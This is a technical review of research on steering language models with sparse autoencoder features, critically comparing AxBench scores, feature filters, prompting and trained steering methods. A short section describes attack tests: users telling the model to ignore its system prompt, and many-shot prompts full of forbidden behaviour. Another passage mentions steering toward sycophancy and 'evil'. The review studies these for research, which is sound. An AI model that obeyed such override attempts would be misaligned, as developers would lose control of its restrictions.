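*AxBench* steers with one SAE feature per concept. If that feature is a poor choice, the score is low even when the SAE has a better one. Both SAE entries choose the feature by the texts that activate it. The plain SAE entry relies on the features' automatic labels. SAE-A records each feature's highest activation on every labelled training text and picks the feature with the best AUROC, which is the probability that a random text with the concept ranks above a random text without it.

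SAE-A detects concepts better than the plain SAE but scored slightly lower on steering (0.157 against 0.165). The linear probe also detects concepts well, but it steers worse than both. So a direction can be good for recognising a concept and almost useless for making a model write about it.

### Why detection and steering come apart

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) detects features, and its decoder provides the directions used to steer the model. SAE training only fits the two to reconstruct activations, without measuring how adding a decoder direction changes what the model writes.

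A language model's activations must carry information about both the current word and the next one. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) describe a layer 8 feature that is active on the word "primary". Moderate steering had no visible effect on a sentence that began "She saw a". Strong steering made the model repeat "school" many times, as if it were continuing a text that had just mentioned "primary". The feature detects "primary", but steering with it mostly produces the word that tends to follow.

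A feature at layer 22 behaves in the opposite way. Its direction promotes the word "hair", although "hair" is not among the tokens that activate it most. When steered with this feature at a suitable strength, the model continued the same sentence with a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. Arad and colleagues call the first kind of feature an input feature and this kind an output feature.

### The output score

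To tell the two kinds apart, Arad and colleagues first find the tokens that a feature promotes. They use a technique called the logit lens, which multiplies the feature's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token scores. They then use the 20 highest-scoring tokens to represent the feature.

The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are also among these 20. For the output score, they give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and amplify the feature with a steering factor of 10. Among the 20 tokens, they take the one that the model now ranks highest as the next token and calculate

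*P* = (1 − *r*/*V*) × *p*

where *p* is the token's probability, *r* its rank and *V* the size of the vocabulary. The output score is *P* with steering minus *P* without it.

The rank makes little difference in practice. A token with a probability of 0.01 can't rank below 100th, and the vocabulary has far more than 100 tokens. An output score of 0.1 therefore means strong steering gives one of the feature's own tokens a probability of about 10%.

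Computing the output score takes about six seconds per feature and requires no examples of the concept. The score doesn't depend on the feature's label, so it can't show whether the label is right. A feature that strongly promotes "hair" gets a high score even if its label is about shoes. The score seems better suited to concepts with a few typical words than to something like a polite tone, which may have no single token that stands for it.

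Arad and colleagues calculated both scores for 100 random features in each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B and the 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, input scores were high and output scores close to zero. In the last third it was the other way round, and few features scored high on both.

In AxBench, the SAE scored slightly lower at the later layer of each model, although the pattern above would suggest better steering there. This is possibly because features in later layers need stronger steering. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the share of features that did not respond at any tested strength ranged from 2.7% at layer 20 of the 9B model to 46% at layer 36.

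In their first test, Arad and colleagues steered each feature on 50 short openings and counted how many of its 20 tokens appeared in the next 20 tokens of text. The average count per text was 0.5 to 0.6 over all features and 1.1 to 1.4 over features with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random did not change the average significantly. This is weak evidence for better steering because the output score and the count use the same 20 tokens. For example, a feature that makes "hair" the most likely next word will also produce "hair" more often.

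### The filter on AxBench

AxBench is a more independent test because its judge compares the text with the Neuronpedia label. Arad and colleagues took the 1,000 concept-feature pairs for Gemma-2-9B, dropped those whose feature had a low output score, and averaged the rest.

| Features kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| At least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
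| At least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| At least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| All features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| All features, as reported in *AxBench* | 0.191 | 0.140 |

Arad and colleagues describe a nearly threefold improvement, measured from the first row to the last. But the score also rises in the last two rows, which use the same features without a filter. At layer 31, about three-quarters of the total gain comes before any filtering. The filter multiplies the score by 1.86 at layer 20 and by 1.21 at layer 31.

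Arad and colleagues suggest that their unfiltered scores are higher because they sampled different instructions or because the judge is unstable. Several other settings also differ.

| Setting | *AxBench* | Arad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | gpt-4o-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Instructions | Alpaca-Eval for every concept | Separate sources for text, math and code concepts |
| Temperature | 1.0 | 0.7 |
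| Steering factor chosen for | Highest overall score | Many promoted tokens and predictable text |
| Averaging | Harmonic mean for each answer, then average | Average of each rating for a concept, then harmonic mean |

Matching the instructions to the concept helps with the one-third of the listed concepts that involve code or mathematics. A model solving a word problem may well use a mathematical concept without steering.

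The order of averaging may matter even more. Averaging each rating across answers before taking the harmonic mean can only raise the score, and it raises the scores of weak methods most. Suppose one of five answers is rated 2 on everything and the other four lack the concept but are otherwise perfect. AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each answer and then averages, which gives 2/5 = 0.4. Averaging the ratings first gives 0.4 for concept and 2 for each of the other two ratings, and their harmonic mean is 0.86. If four of the five answers succeed, the score rises only from 1.6 to 1.85.

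For this reason, the filtered scores are not comparable with AxBench's scores for other methods. Arad and colleagues conclude that the filtered SAE is the best representation-based method at layer 31, where it scores 0.470 and ReFT-r1 scores 0.401. But they did not rerun ReFT-r1, which would probably also score higher under their rule. At layer 20, they report that the SAE reaches 90.7% of the best method's score. That percentage matches a comparison with LoRA, which scored 0.602, but ReFT-r1 scored higher at 0.630, and the SAE reaches 86.7% of that score.

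The comparison between filtered and unfiltered features is sounder, because both went through the same procedure. The averaging rule may understate the filter's effect, because it raises the lower score more.

### How many concepts are left

Arad and colleagues don't report how many AxBench concepts pass the filter. A threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features in their own random sample from all layers, and the best AxBench results use a threshold of 0.1.

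The scores put an upper limit on the share of concepts kept. The unfiltered average includes both kept and dropped concepts, and the dropped ones can't score below zero, so the kept share is at most 0.293/0.546, or 54%, at layer 20 and 0.387/0.470, or 82%, at layer 31. The true shares are probably much lower, because dropped concepts rarely all score zero.

The average becomes imprecise when few concepts are left. If 50 of the 500 concepts remained at layer 20, the margin of error on the average of 0.546 could be as wide as ±0.25. The average at that layer also doesn't rise steadily with the threshold. It falls from 0.373 to 0.338 when the threshold goes from 0.001 to 0.01, so the features removed in that step steered better on average than the ones that stayed.

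A later paper, *From Input to Output* (2026), casts more doubt on the filter. It compares filters on AxBench's 500 concepts for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, using the same generated texts and held-out scores for each. It plots the average score against coverage, the share of pairs that a filter keeps, and measures the area under the curve. In the paper's own filter, a language model predicts whether a feature will steer well from descriptions of what activates the feature and what changes when it is amplified.

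The area for this filter was 30.5% larger than for the output score and 23.2% larger than for no filter. If both figures refer to the same area, the output score's area was about 6% smaller than with no filter. The area combines results at every level of coverage, so the output score could still help when it keeps only a few features. But the gain at layer 20 of the larger model evidently doesn't carry over to every site.

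### Do interpretable features steer better?

Researchers often judge an SAE by how well people or language models can explain its features. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* tests whether SAEs with more explainable features are also better for steering a model's output. Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B, covering five architectures and six levels of sparsity.

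A language model reads 15 short passages with a feature's active tokens marked and writes a description of the feature. It then uses the description to predict which of 14 new, unmarked passages activate the feature, and the interpretability score is the share of correct predictions. The steering score is calculated as in AxBench, on 100 of each SAE's own features, with their descriptions as the concepts.

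Across all 90 SAEs, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between interpretability and steering scores was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. In a random pair of these SAEs, the more interpretable one is also better at steering about 65% of the time. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs and slightly negative in the two least sparse groups.

If input and output features differ, we would expect a weak link, because this interpretability score only measures how predictable a feature's activations are. However, the correlation compares whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether the more interpretable features *within* an SAE are better for steering.

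Wang and colleagues then propose another criterion for choosing features, Δ Token Confidence. They amplify a feature by a factor of 10 after the words "From my experience," and measure the change in −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the most likely next token. The features that change this value most, in either direction, become candidates. Unlike the output score, this criterion ignores which token becomes more likely, so a feature that simply disrupts the model can also rank high.

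| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by Δ Token Confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selecting features roughly doubles the scores or more, but part of this gain comes from how Wang and colleagues selected them. They formed several sets of top-ranked features, some with only one to five features per direction, tested each set on steering, and kept the best set for each SAE. They therefore chose features partly by their steering scores, then reported the steering scores of those features.

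Choosing the number of features that gives the best result can make even a useless criterion look good. Suppose a tenth of an SAE's features score 1, the rest score 0, and the ranking is random. The true average is 0.10, but testing the top one, two, three, four and five features and reporting the best of the five averages gives 0.21 on average. The table uses the same set sizes for the output score as for Δ Token Confidence, so if those sizes were chosen to suit Δ Token Confidence, the output score benefits less.

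Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, but the table gives improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%, which average about 30%. The larger figure may come from averaging the percentage gains of individual SAEs, since even a small gain on a very low score is a large percentage gain and raises the average.

They also conclude that interpretability no longer predicts steering once the best features are selected, with a correlation of −0.07. But that is the correlation between interpretability and the percentage gain from selection, so interpretability could still correlate clearly with the final steering score. For example, an SAE whose score rises from 0.10 to 0.30 gains 200%, while one that rises from 0.20 to 0.40 gains 100% but still steers better.

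### Matching features to forum tags

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic labels with tags, such as "baseball", that users attach to their own posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. They used 11 forums, on subjects from cooking to law, and looked for the SAE feature whose activity best matches each tag.

For each post, they calculate the share of tokens on which a feature is active. If the share is above a threshold, the feature predicts that the post has the tag. They try thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and keep the one with the highest calibrated F1:

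calibrated F1 = 2TP / (2TP + *w* FP + FN), with *w* = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π))

TP counts the posts where both the feature and the tag mark the topic as present, FP the posts where only the feature does, and FN the posts where only the tag does. π is the share of posts with the tag, and the researchers set π₀. With *w* = 1, the score is the ordinary F1, which tends to be higher for common tags. The weight *w* removes this effect by scoring every tag as if it occurred in the same share π₀ of posts.

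Jørgensen and Hansen set π₀ to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, *w* is about 10, so one false positive counts as much as ten misses. This raises the threshold, so the match depends on posts that mention the topic a lot. They think this suits forum data because users often leave out tags for side topics. For example, a post about applying for a PhD in Europe may have no tag for Europe.

They keep only tags with at least 50 posts and features with an output score of at least 0.001. From the remaining feature-tag pairs, they take the 50 with the highest calibrated F1.

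They test each pair on 20 instructions from Alpaca-Eval at 20 steering strengths, spaced evenly from 100 to 575. They choose a strength using 15 instructions and score it on the other five, repeat this until every instruction has been used for scoring, and average the results over ten random splits. AxBench chose the strength using five instructions and a much coarser list of strengths. In the earlier example with success rates of 30% and 20%, using 15 answers instead of five to choose the strength reduces the chance of picking the worse one from 36% to about 26%.

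Choosing a separate strength for each pair can't explain their higher scores, because AxBench, contrary to their description, also chose one for each concept.

At layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B, the SAE's average score on several forums was about as high as the scores AxBench reports for LoRA on the same model (0.602 and 0.580), but lower than prompting's. Jørgensen and Hansen did not manage to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the same method.

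### Is the SAE on par with LoRA?

The LoRA figures come from AxBench's own concepts at layers 20 and 31. Jørgensen and Hansen did not train LoRA on the forum tags. Prompting scored clearly higher with those tags than with Neuronpedia labels, possibly because a tag like "alcohol" makes a clearer prompt than a long description. LoRA would probably score higher with the tags too. They therefore compare an SAE on easy concepts with LoRA on harder ones, which doesn't show that the two steer equally well.

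The improvement over AxBench's SAE score is more convincing. As a control, Jørgensen and Hansen ran the same procedure on 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels and got results largely in line with AxBench's. The finer search, the clamping and the new instructions therefore can't account for most of the gain.

The control features came from less sparse SAEs than the selected ones, so the comparison varied sparsity as well as the features. In a separate comparison, sparsity made little difference, and leaving out the output score lowered the results only modestly. Most of the benefit must then come from matching features to tags, a detection-based criterion. This is surprising because SAE-A also used labelled data to find the best detector and gained nothing.

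SAE-A assigns a feature to each of the 500 concepts, even when the best match is poor, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen keep only the 50 best matches. A near-perfect match may indicate that a feature will steer well, even if the best available match usually doesn't.

They also compared selected and random features while keeping the Neuronpedia labels for both. The selected features steered better, even without the output score, so changing the label is not the whole explanation. But a feature that matches the tag "baseball" probably has a simple Neuronpedia label too, so this comparison can't fully separate better features from easier concepts.

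On the concept rating alone, the gap between the SAE and prompting mostly closed, so the remaining gap in the overall score must come largely from the instruct and fluency ratings. With the "China" feature, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The judge gave it 2 for the concept and 0 for following the instruction, so the overall score was 0. With the "alcohol" feature, the model translated "good evening" into French correctly but then added a warning about drinking, and the response scored 1.5.

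### Steerable features or requested concepts

None of these filters provides a better feature for a concept in AxBench. Arad and colleagues use AxBench's pairs of concepts and features, and drop some of them. The average over all 500 concepts at layer 20 is still 0.293, because the filter doesn't change the steering. Someone who wants a model to mention rental equipment gets no help if the filter has removed the feature for that concept.

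Filtering is still reasonable for some purposes. The output score is available before steering, so a developer could use the SAE for concepts where it has a suitable feature and another method for the rest. This makes sense only if the SAE does better than the other method on the concepts it is used for. Arad and colleagues don't show this, because they quote the other methods' scores on all 500 concepts, and neither do Wang and colleagues, who compare only SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen found that prompting did better than the SAE on the selected concepts.

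The missing experiment is a search for the best *steering* feature for each concept on the list. Computing an output score takes six seconds per feature, so scoring all of the roughly 16,000 features in a Gemma Scope SAE would take about 27 hours on one GPU, and researchers would need to do it only once. They could then compare the tokens each feature promotes with each concept, and test the best match for every concept without dropping any.

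Using more features per concept is unlikely to remove the need for this search. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) steered with the top *k* features under several ranking methods, and results did not improve steadily with *k* under any of them. Beyond some point, features with little or the opposite effect outweighed the useful ones.

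## Which baselines are included, and what information do they get?

Choosing a better feature raises the SAE's score, but its rank also depends on which other methods are in the comparison. The twelve methods in *AxBench* get information about a concept in very different ways.

### What each method gets

In the table, "yes" in the last column means that the method is trained to make the model give a higher probability to responses that contain the concept.

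| Method | Average score | Information about the concept | Trained on the model's output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | Its description, which gpt-4o-mini turns into an instruction | No training |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 72 responses with the concept | Yes |
| SFT | 0.676 | 72 responses with the concept | Yes |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 72 responses with the concept | Yes |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 144 examples, half with the concept | Yes |
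| DiffMean | 0.239 | 144 labelled examples | No |
| SAE | 0.165 | A pretrained feature with a matching label | No |
| SAE-A | 0.157 | 144 labelled examples, used to pick a pretrained feature | No |
| LAT | 0.127 | The examples, paired at random | No |
| PCA | 0.105 | 72 examples with the concept | No |
| Probe | 0.098 | 144 labelled examples | No |
| SSV | 0.026 | 72 responses with the concept | Yes |

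Every method that adds a direction, including the plain SAE, also benefits from the judge's ratings of 70 answers per concept, which are used in the search for a steering factor. Prompting and finetuning don't get this feedback.

Labelled examples alone don't produce a high score. The probe, PCA and LAT all get examples of the concept, yet they score lower than the plain SAE, which gets none. SAE-A has the same 144 examples as DiffMean and still does no better than the plain SAE.

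Training on the model's output seems to matter more. Four of the five methods that do this score above 0.5. The fifth, SSV, scores lowest of all the methods, but later results suggest that its implementation is the cause. DiffMean, the two SAE entries, LAT, PCA and the probe get their directions from activations alone, and all score below 0.25. The plain SAE has the second-highest score in this group.

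The exact number of examples probably matters less. *AxBench* trained ReFT-r1 on 6 to 144 examples for each of ten concepts. At the earlier layers, scores rose with more data and then levelled off.

### An instruction close to the scoring rule

The prompting baseline gets no examples but does get a clear description of the task. AxBench has gpt-4o-mini write a prompt that directs the model to refer to the concept "even if it doesn't directly answer the question or seems out of context". The concept judge rates whether the concept is present and ignores grammar and logical coherence, so a model that follows the prompt does almost exactly what the concept rating rewards.

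The supervised methods learn from texts written to a similar instruction. gpt-4o-mini writes the positive examples and is told to relate each response to the concept even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent. SAE features are not influenced by any comparable instruction, because SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations accurately from few active features, regardless of which concept someone later wants to steer towards.

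The sample outputs show the difference this can make. For the concept "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences", the generated prompt includes suggestions such as mentioning the joy of a sunny day when someone asks about the weather. Asked about natural selection, the prompted model compares it to an artist working on a sculpture, then explains how birds' beaks evolve. This answer gets an overall score of 1.5 based on the judge's ratings. The SAE-steered model's answer is also cheerful, describing natural selection as a successful event with enthusiastic participants, but it doesn't explain natural selection and scores 1.2.

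Careful prompt writing doesn't seem to explain much of prompting's score. Bao and colleagues generated their own steering prompts for Gemma-2-9B, averaging 93 tokens, and got 1.079, almost the same as AxBench's 1.075. Xenos and colleagues got 1.03 with a simpler instruction, although they also used a different judge.

It is fair for a prompt to describe the task, since any user could write the same instruction. But this task suits prompting unusually well, because "Mention rental equipment in every answer" fully specifies what the judge checks for, and developers have trained these models to follow such instructions. Prompting may have less of an advantage when the desired behaviour is hard to put into words.

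### How the headline depends on the entries

Removing a method from the comparison doesn't change the other methods' scores or their order, but it can change the main conclusion.

| Methods compared | Leader | Rank of the plain SAE |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve | Prompting, 0.894 | 7th |
| Without prompting | LoReFT, 0.741 | 6th |
| Also without finetuning | ReFT-r1, 0.543 | 3rd |
| Also without ReFT-r1 | DiffMean, 0.239 | 2nd |
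| Also without DiffMean | SAE, 0.165 | 1st |

A paper that compared SAEs only with linear probes, PCA and LAT could have reported from the same data that SAEs steer best and don't need labels. If it had also included DiffMean, SAEs would have lost, but clearly only at the earlier layer of each model, and bad labels alone could explain the margin. SAEs lose by a large margin only to prompting, the three finetuning methods and ReFT-r1, which *AxBench* introduced.

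The claim that SAEs are "not competitive" depends more on the choice of baselines than on most of the other decisions. It is well supported if the baselines include prompting and finetuning, but the SAE was competitive among methods that find directions without training on the model's output.

### When a low score reflects the implementation

A baseline's score also depends on how well the researchers set it up. SSV learns from the same responses as LoRA and LoReFT, but it averaged 0.026. Besides the fixed strength during training, a mismatch between training and testing may also have lowered its score. Training adds the learned vector once, but in testing AxBench multiplies it by the steering factor and the concept's largest activation. If that activation is 50, even a factor of 0.2 adds ten times the vector used in training.

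The other directions, except SSV, avoid this problem because they have length 1. *AxBench* exempts SSV because it was hard to steer with at that length.

To save computing power, *AxBench* chose the training settings for SSV, ReFT-r1 and the probe based on how well each method detected ten sample concepts. SSV detects concepts almost as well as the best methods, so this procedure would not have revealed that it could barely steer.

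In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) retrained a steering vector with the same basic objective. They varied the steering factor during training and tried 72 combinations of settings for each method-objective pair. They also retrained LoRA and LoReFT. The table gives averages over the four AxBench sites.

| Method | AxBench | Retrained, same basic objective |
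|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 0.026 | 0.650 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.640 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.751 |

Retraining barely changed the finetuning scores but raised the steering vector's score slightly above LoRA's. AxBench's finetuning baselines were evidently well tuned, but its supervised steering vector was not, so part of the reported gap between steering and finetuning came from differences in implementation quality.

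The new results also weaken *AxBench*'s suggestion that ReFT-r1 may succeed because it learns detection and steering together. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) trained a plain steering vector to make the example responses more probable, with no detection component. At layer 20 it scored 0.504 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.633 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.509 and 0.630 for ReFT-r1. Training on the model's output seems to be enough to reach these scores.

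The SAE may also have been at a disadvantage on Gemma-2-2B, where AxBench applied SAEs trained on the base model to the instruction-tuned model. For Gemma-2-9B, it used SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned version. The SAE's average is 69% of DiffMean's on both models, whereas it should be a lower percentage on Gemma-2-2B if the mismatch did much harm. This is only a rough check because the concepts and SAEs also differ between the models, but it gives no sign that the mismatch was a major cause of the SAE's low score.

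### Stronger supervised steering

Wu, Yu and colleagues also introduced a new training objective, reference-free preference steering (RePS). Ordinary training only makes the response with the concept more probable. RePS uses pairs of responses to the same request, one with the concept (*y*⁺) and one without it (*y*⁻), and trains the steered model to prefer the first. It increases

Δ = (β/|*y*⁺|) log *p*(*y*⁺) − (1/|*y*⁻|) log *p*(*y*⁻)

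where *p* is the steered model's probability for a response and |*y*| is the response's length in tokens. The weight β is the difference between the unsteered model's log-probabilities for *y*⁻ and *y*⁺, or 1 if that is larger. A response that the unsteered model finds very unlikely, such as programming advice that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, therefore gets more weight.

A second term trains the steering direction *w* to suppress a concept as well as add it. This term removes the part of the activation *h* that points along *w*, replacing *h* with *h* − max(0, *h*·*w*)*w*/‖*w*‖², and rewards the model for preferring *y*⁻.

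The training objective makes a large difference. BiPO, an earlier preference method, keeps the steered model close to the unsteered one. Its steering vectors averaged 0.192 on the four AxBench sites, not much more than the SAE, while those trained with RePS averaged 0.720. The table compares RePS with prompting, including on two newer Gemma 3 models.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
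|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Steering vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT, RePS | 0.758 | 0.805 | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.651 | 0.436 |

Methods trained with RePS beat prompting at both layers of the smallest model, but prompting leads by 0.18 to 0.31 in the four tests on larger models. Although the Gemma 3 tests use only 100 concepts, prompting's leads of 0.26 and 0.28 there are probably not due to chance, because the 95% margin of error on each is at most about 0.25. The Gemma 3 scores aren't comparable with the Gemma 2 scores, because Gemma 3's answers could be up to 768 tokens long and Gemma 2's only 128.

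### Learning from the prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte trained steering methods to imitate prompting. They fed the same response through the model with and without the steering prompt and compared the activations at each token. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token.

Their method therefore adds α · max(0, *h*·*u* + *b*) · *w* to each activation *h*. The learned values *u* and *b* determine how strongly to steer at each token, and *w* is the steering direction. Training makes the resulting activations as similar as possible to those the prompt produces. A-PSR is the version that steers at every layer.

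At layer 20, the scores on AxBench are:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Constant vector at every layer, imitating the prompt | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Constant vector at one layer, imitating the prompt | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| SAE | 0.151 | 0.191 |

HyperSteer (2025) uses a second network to predict an intervention from the user's request and the steering instruction. Its lead over prompting is too small to mean much. A-PSR's lead is more convincing, even though Heyman and Vandeputte copied the prompting scores from *AxBench* instead of rerunning prompting themselves. Yang and colleagues ran both methods under one protocol, and A-PSR also scored higher there.

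So prompting no longer has the highest overall score on these two Gemma 2 models. But A-PSR gets more information than prompting, because it learns from the steering prompt as well as 72 example responses. Its gain comes from a higher concept rating, and on the smaller model relevance drops noticeably. All of these methods need training data for the concept, so they don't help the SAE, and they make its relative position worse.

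### Other tasks

The ranking of prompting and steering also depends on the task. Heyman and Vandeputte tested format instructions from IFEval, such as requirements to divide an answer into sections. A program checks whether the model followed them, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion of what counts as a concept. The table gives the percentage of instructions followed. This version of A-PSR was trained to make good responses more probable, because training it to imitate the prompt's activations worked less well for this task.

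| Model | Prompting | A-PSR | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.5 | 69.0 | 82.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 66.8 | 68.7 | 86.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.8 | 61.1 | 82.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.7 | 71.9 | 87.6 |

Prompting and A-PSR are close on three models, and prompting is far ahead on Gemma-2-9B. One reason is that five of the 12 instruction types contain a detail that varies, such as the number of sections, which a prompt can include but a single steering direction can't. Without those five types, A-PSR beats prompting on three of the four models.

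Combining prompting and steering works better than either alone on every model. It also makes the text less coherent. On Gemma-2-9B, the coherence score falls from 94.8 with prompting alone to 80.0 with both. A benchmark that only compares prompting against steering doesn't test this combination, which a developer could easily use.

Activation steering can do better than prompting at making models express personality traits. Heyman and Vandeputte tested sycophancy, "evil" and a tendency to hallucinate, comparing methods at the coherence level that prompting reached. On Qwen2.5-7B, the steering method A-PSR scored 83.9 out of 100 for expressing the traits, and prompting scored 71.6. On two Llama models, A-PSR led by only about a point. Steering with a difference of means scored between 29 and 35 on the three models, so if it had been the only steering method tested, prompting would have looked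 better than steering.

Prompting does well at more than inserting concepts into text. Studdiford and colleagues reported in May 2025 that it also outperformed other steering methods when they compared models' similarity judgments with people's.

### Suppression and attacks

Wu, Yu and colleagues also tested whether methods could keep a concept out of an answer when the user's request invites it. They reversed the concept rating, so an answer without the concept gets 2. Prompting again scored highest, with 1.297 on Gemma-3-12B and 1.258 on Gemma-3-27B, compared with 1.035 and 1.031 for a RePS steering vector.

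The order changed when the user tried to override the restriction. This test used 20 rules that a program can check, and the user told the model to ignore its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions).

| Suppression under attack | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt before the user's request | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| System prompt after the user's request | 0.171 | 0.135 |
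| Steering vector, RePS | 0.870 | 0.734 |

A model that follows instructions well also follows instructions to ignore earlier ones. A steering vector is harder to override because the user's text can't remove it. In a second attack, the user filled the prompt with many examples of the forbidden behaviour. Against this attack, the steering vector worked much better than a system prompt placed before the request, but only about as well as one placed after it.

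AxBench's steering test has no hostile user, so it can't measure this advantage. However, the result applies to trained steering vectors. SAE features weren't tested this way, and a feature that barely suppresses a concept in ordinary use would help little under attack.

### Must an SAE beat a prompt?

The case for including prompting is practical. *AxBench* sets out to test whether steering is a viable alternative to prompting and finetuning, the ways people already control models. Someone who wants a chatbot to mention baseball can ask for that in a one-sentence prompt. If an SAE does the job worse, that person won't care that the SAE had less information or that developers trained the model to follow instructions.

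Jørgensen and Hansen, who think the comparison can seem unfair, largely accept this for practical use. They describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model, which makes it less useful in production. They see its value in research, where it can confirm that a feature's label describes what the feature does. For that purpose, steering an SAE feature only needs to produce the labelled concept more often than steering an unrelated feature would, even if a prompt works better.

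*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) divides tasks by whether the concept is an input or an output. In steering and concept detection, the researcher names the concept first, and many methods can use that knowledge. In discovery, the researcher wants to find out which concepts matter. A supervised method needs a concept before it can collect examples, but an SAE has already produced a long list of candidates.

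One of their examples is learning what makes people click on news headlines. Researchers train an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, select the features that predict clicks, and have a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain topic get more clicks. In the work they cite, this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word counts or prompting a language model, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

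In another example, a model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Researchers found that a feature for "rabbit", the last word of the second line, was active before the model began that line. This suggested that the model plans its rhymes, and further interventions supported the idea. Nobody would have known beforehand to collect examples of "rabbit".

Unreliable features also do less harm in discovery than in steering. Once researchers have used an SAE to form the hypothesis that a topic attracts clicks, they can label headlines for that topic directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE. The new labels correct for any relevant headlines the feature missed. In steering, the feature changes the output directly, so one that only partly matches its concept makes the output worse.

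This argument explains why SAEs can be useful despite AxBench, but it doesn't change the steering result. The concepts in AxBench had already been discovered with SAEs, and other methods were still better at steering with them. It would be sensible to find a concept with an SAE and then control it with a prompt or a trained vector. *AxBench* also describes supervised methods and SAEs as complementary.

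The distinction between known and unknown concepts also doesn't fully explain which methods perform better. The probe, PCA and LAT didn't beat the SAE despite having supervision, and supervision didn't help SAE-A either. Peng and colleagues concede that SAEs may become useful for known concepts, and that someone who cares mainly about steering has less reason to invest in SAE research.

Discovery needs baselines too. The headline study compares SAEs with several other ways of generating hypotheses. For the rhyming example, Peng and colleagues cite interventions that support the finding, but they don't compare the SAE with another method that might have found the same plan. Such a comparison would have to give each method the same texts and the same amount of help from a language model. Otherwise, it would raise the same questions as AxBench about what information each method gets.

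## Do concept-detection results depend on the same kinds of choice?

Concept detection, which makes up half of AxBench, involves some of the same choices as steering. Researchers still have to choose a feature and baselines, but they avoid two of the most troublesome decisions, which are how strongly to steer and how to rate the steered answers. They also have to decide how to combine token scores into one score for each passage, and which metric to compute from the passage scores.

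Wu and colleagues report AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The table shows averages over the four sites.

| Method | Average AUROC | Where the detector comes from |
|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 0.942 | Difference between the mean activations of labelled texts |
| Probe | 0.940 | Classifier trained on activations of labelled texts |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | Direction trained for detection and steering together |
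| Prompting | 0.929 | A language model reads the text and judges it |
| SAE-A | 0.917 | Pretrained feature, chosen with labelled texts |
| Bag-of-words | 0.914 | Classifier trained on word counts, without activations |
| SAE | 0.695 | Pretrained feature whose label is the concept |

With 500 concepts at each of four sites, the choice of concepts gives a margin of error of at most about ±0.012 for the first six methods and ±0.020 for the plain SAE. DiffMean and the probe are effectively tied, and so are SAE-A and the word counts. The plain SAE scores far below all of them.

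### Choosing the feature with labels

Picking the SAE's feature with labelled texts, as SAE-A does, raises the score from 0.695 to 0.917, which closes 90% of the gap to DiffMean. So for most concepts the SAE did contain a good detector, and the automatic label pointed to a different feature. (The same switch did nothing for steering.)

SAE-A reaches an AUROC of 0.917 on new texts, so luck in choosing the best feature can't explain the improvement. If all of an SAE's roughly 16,000 features were useless, the best of them would still reach about 0.69 on the 144 training texts by chance, but it would score 0.5 on new texts.

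Wrong labels or missed texts could each explain the plain SAE's low average AUROC of 0.695. If features with correct labels detect their concepts as well as SAE-A does, and features with wrong labels do no better than guessing, 53% of the labels would have to be wrong to produce that average. A correctly labeled feature would also score 0.695 if it never activated on texts without the concept and failed to activate on 61% of the texts with it, because a tie between a text with the concept and one without it counts as half a point. Both problems probably contribute.

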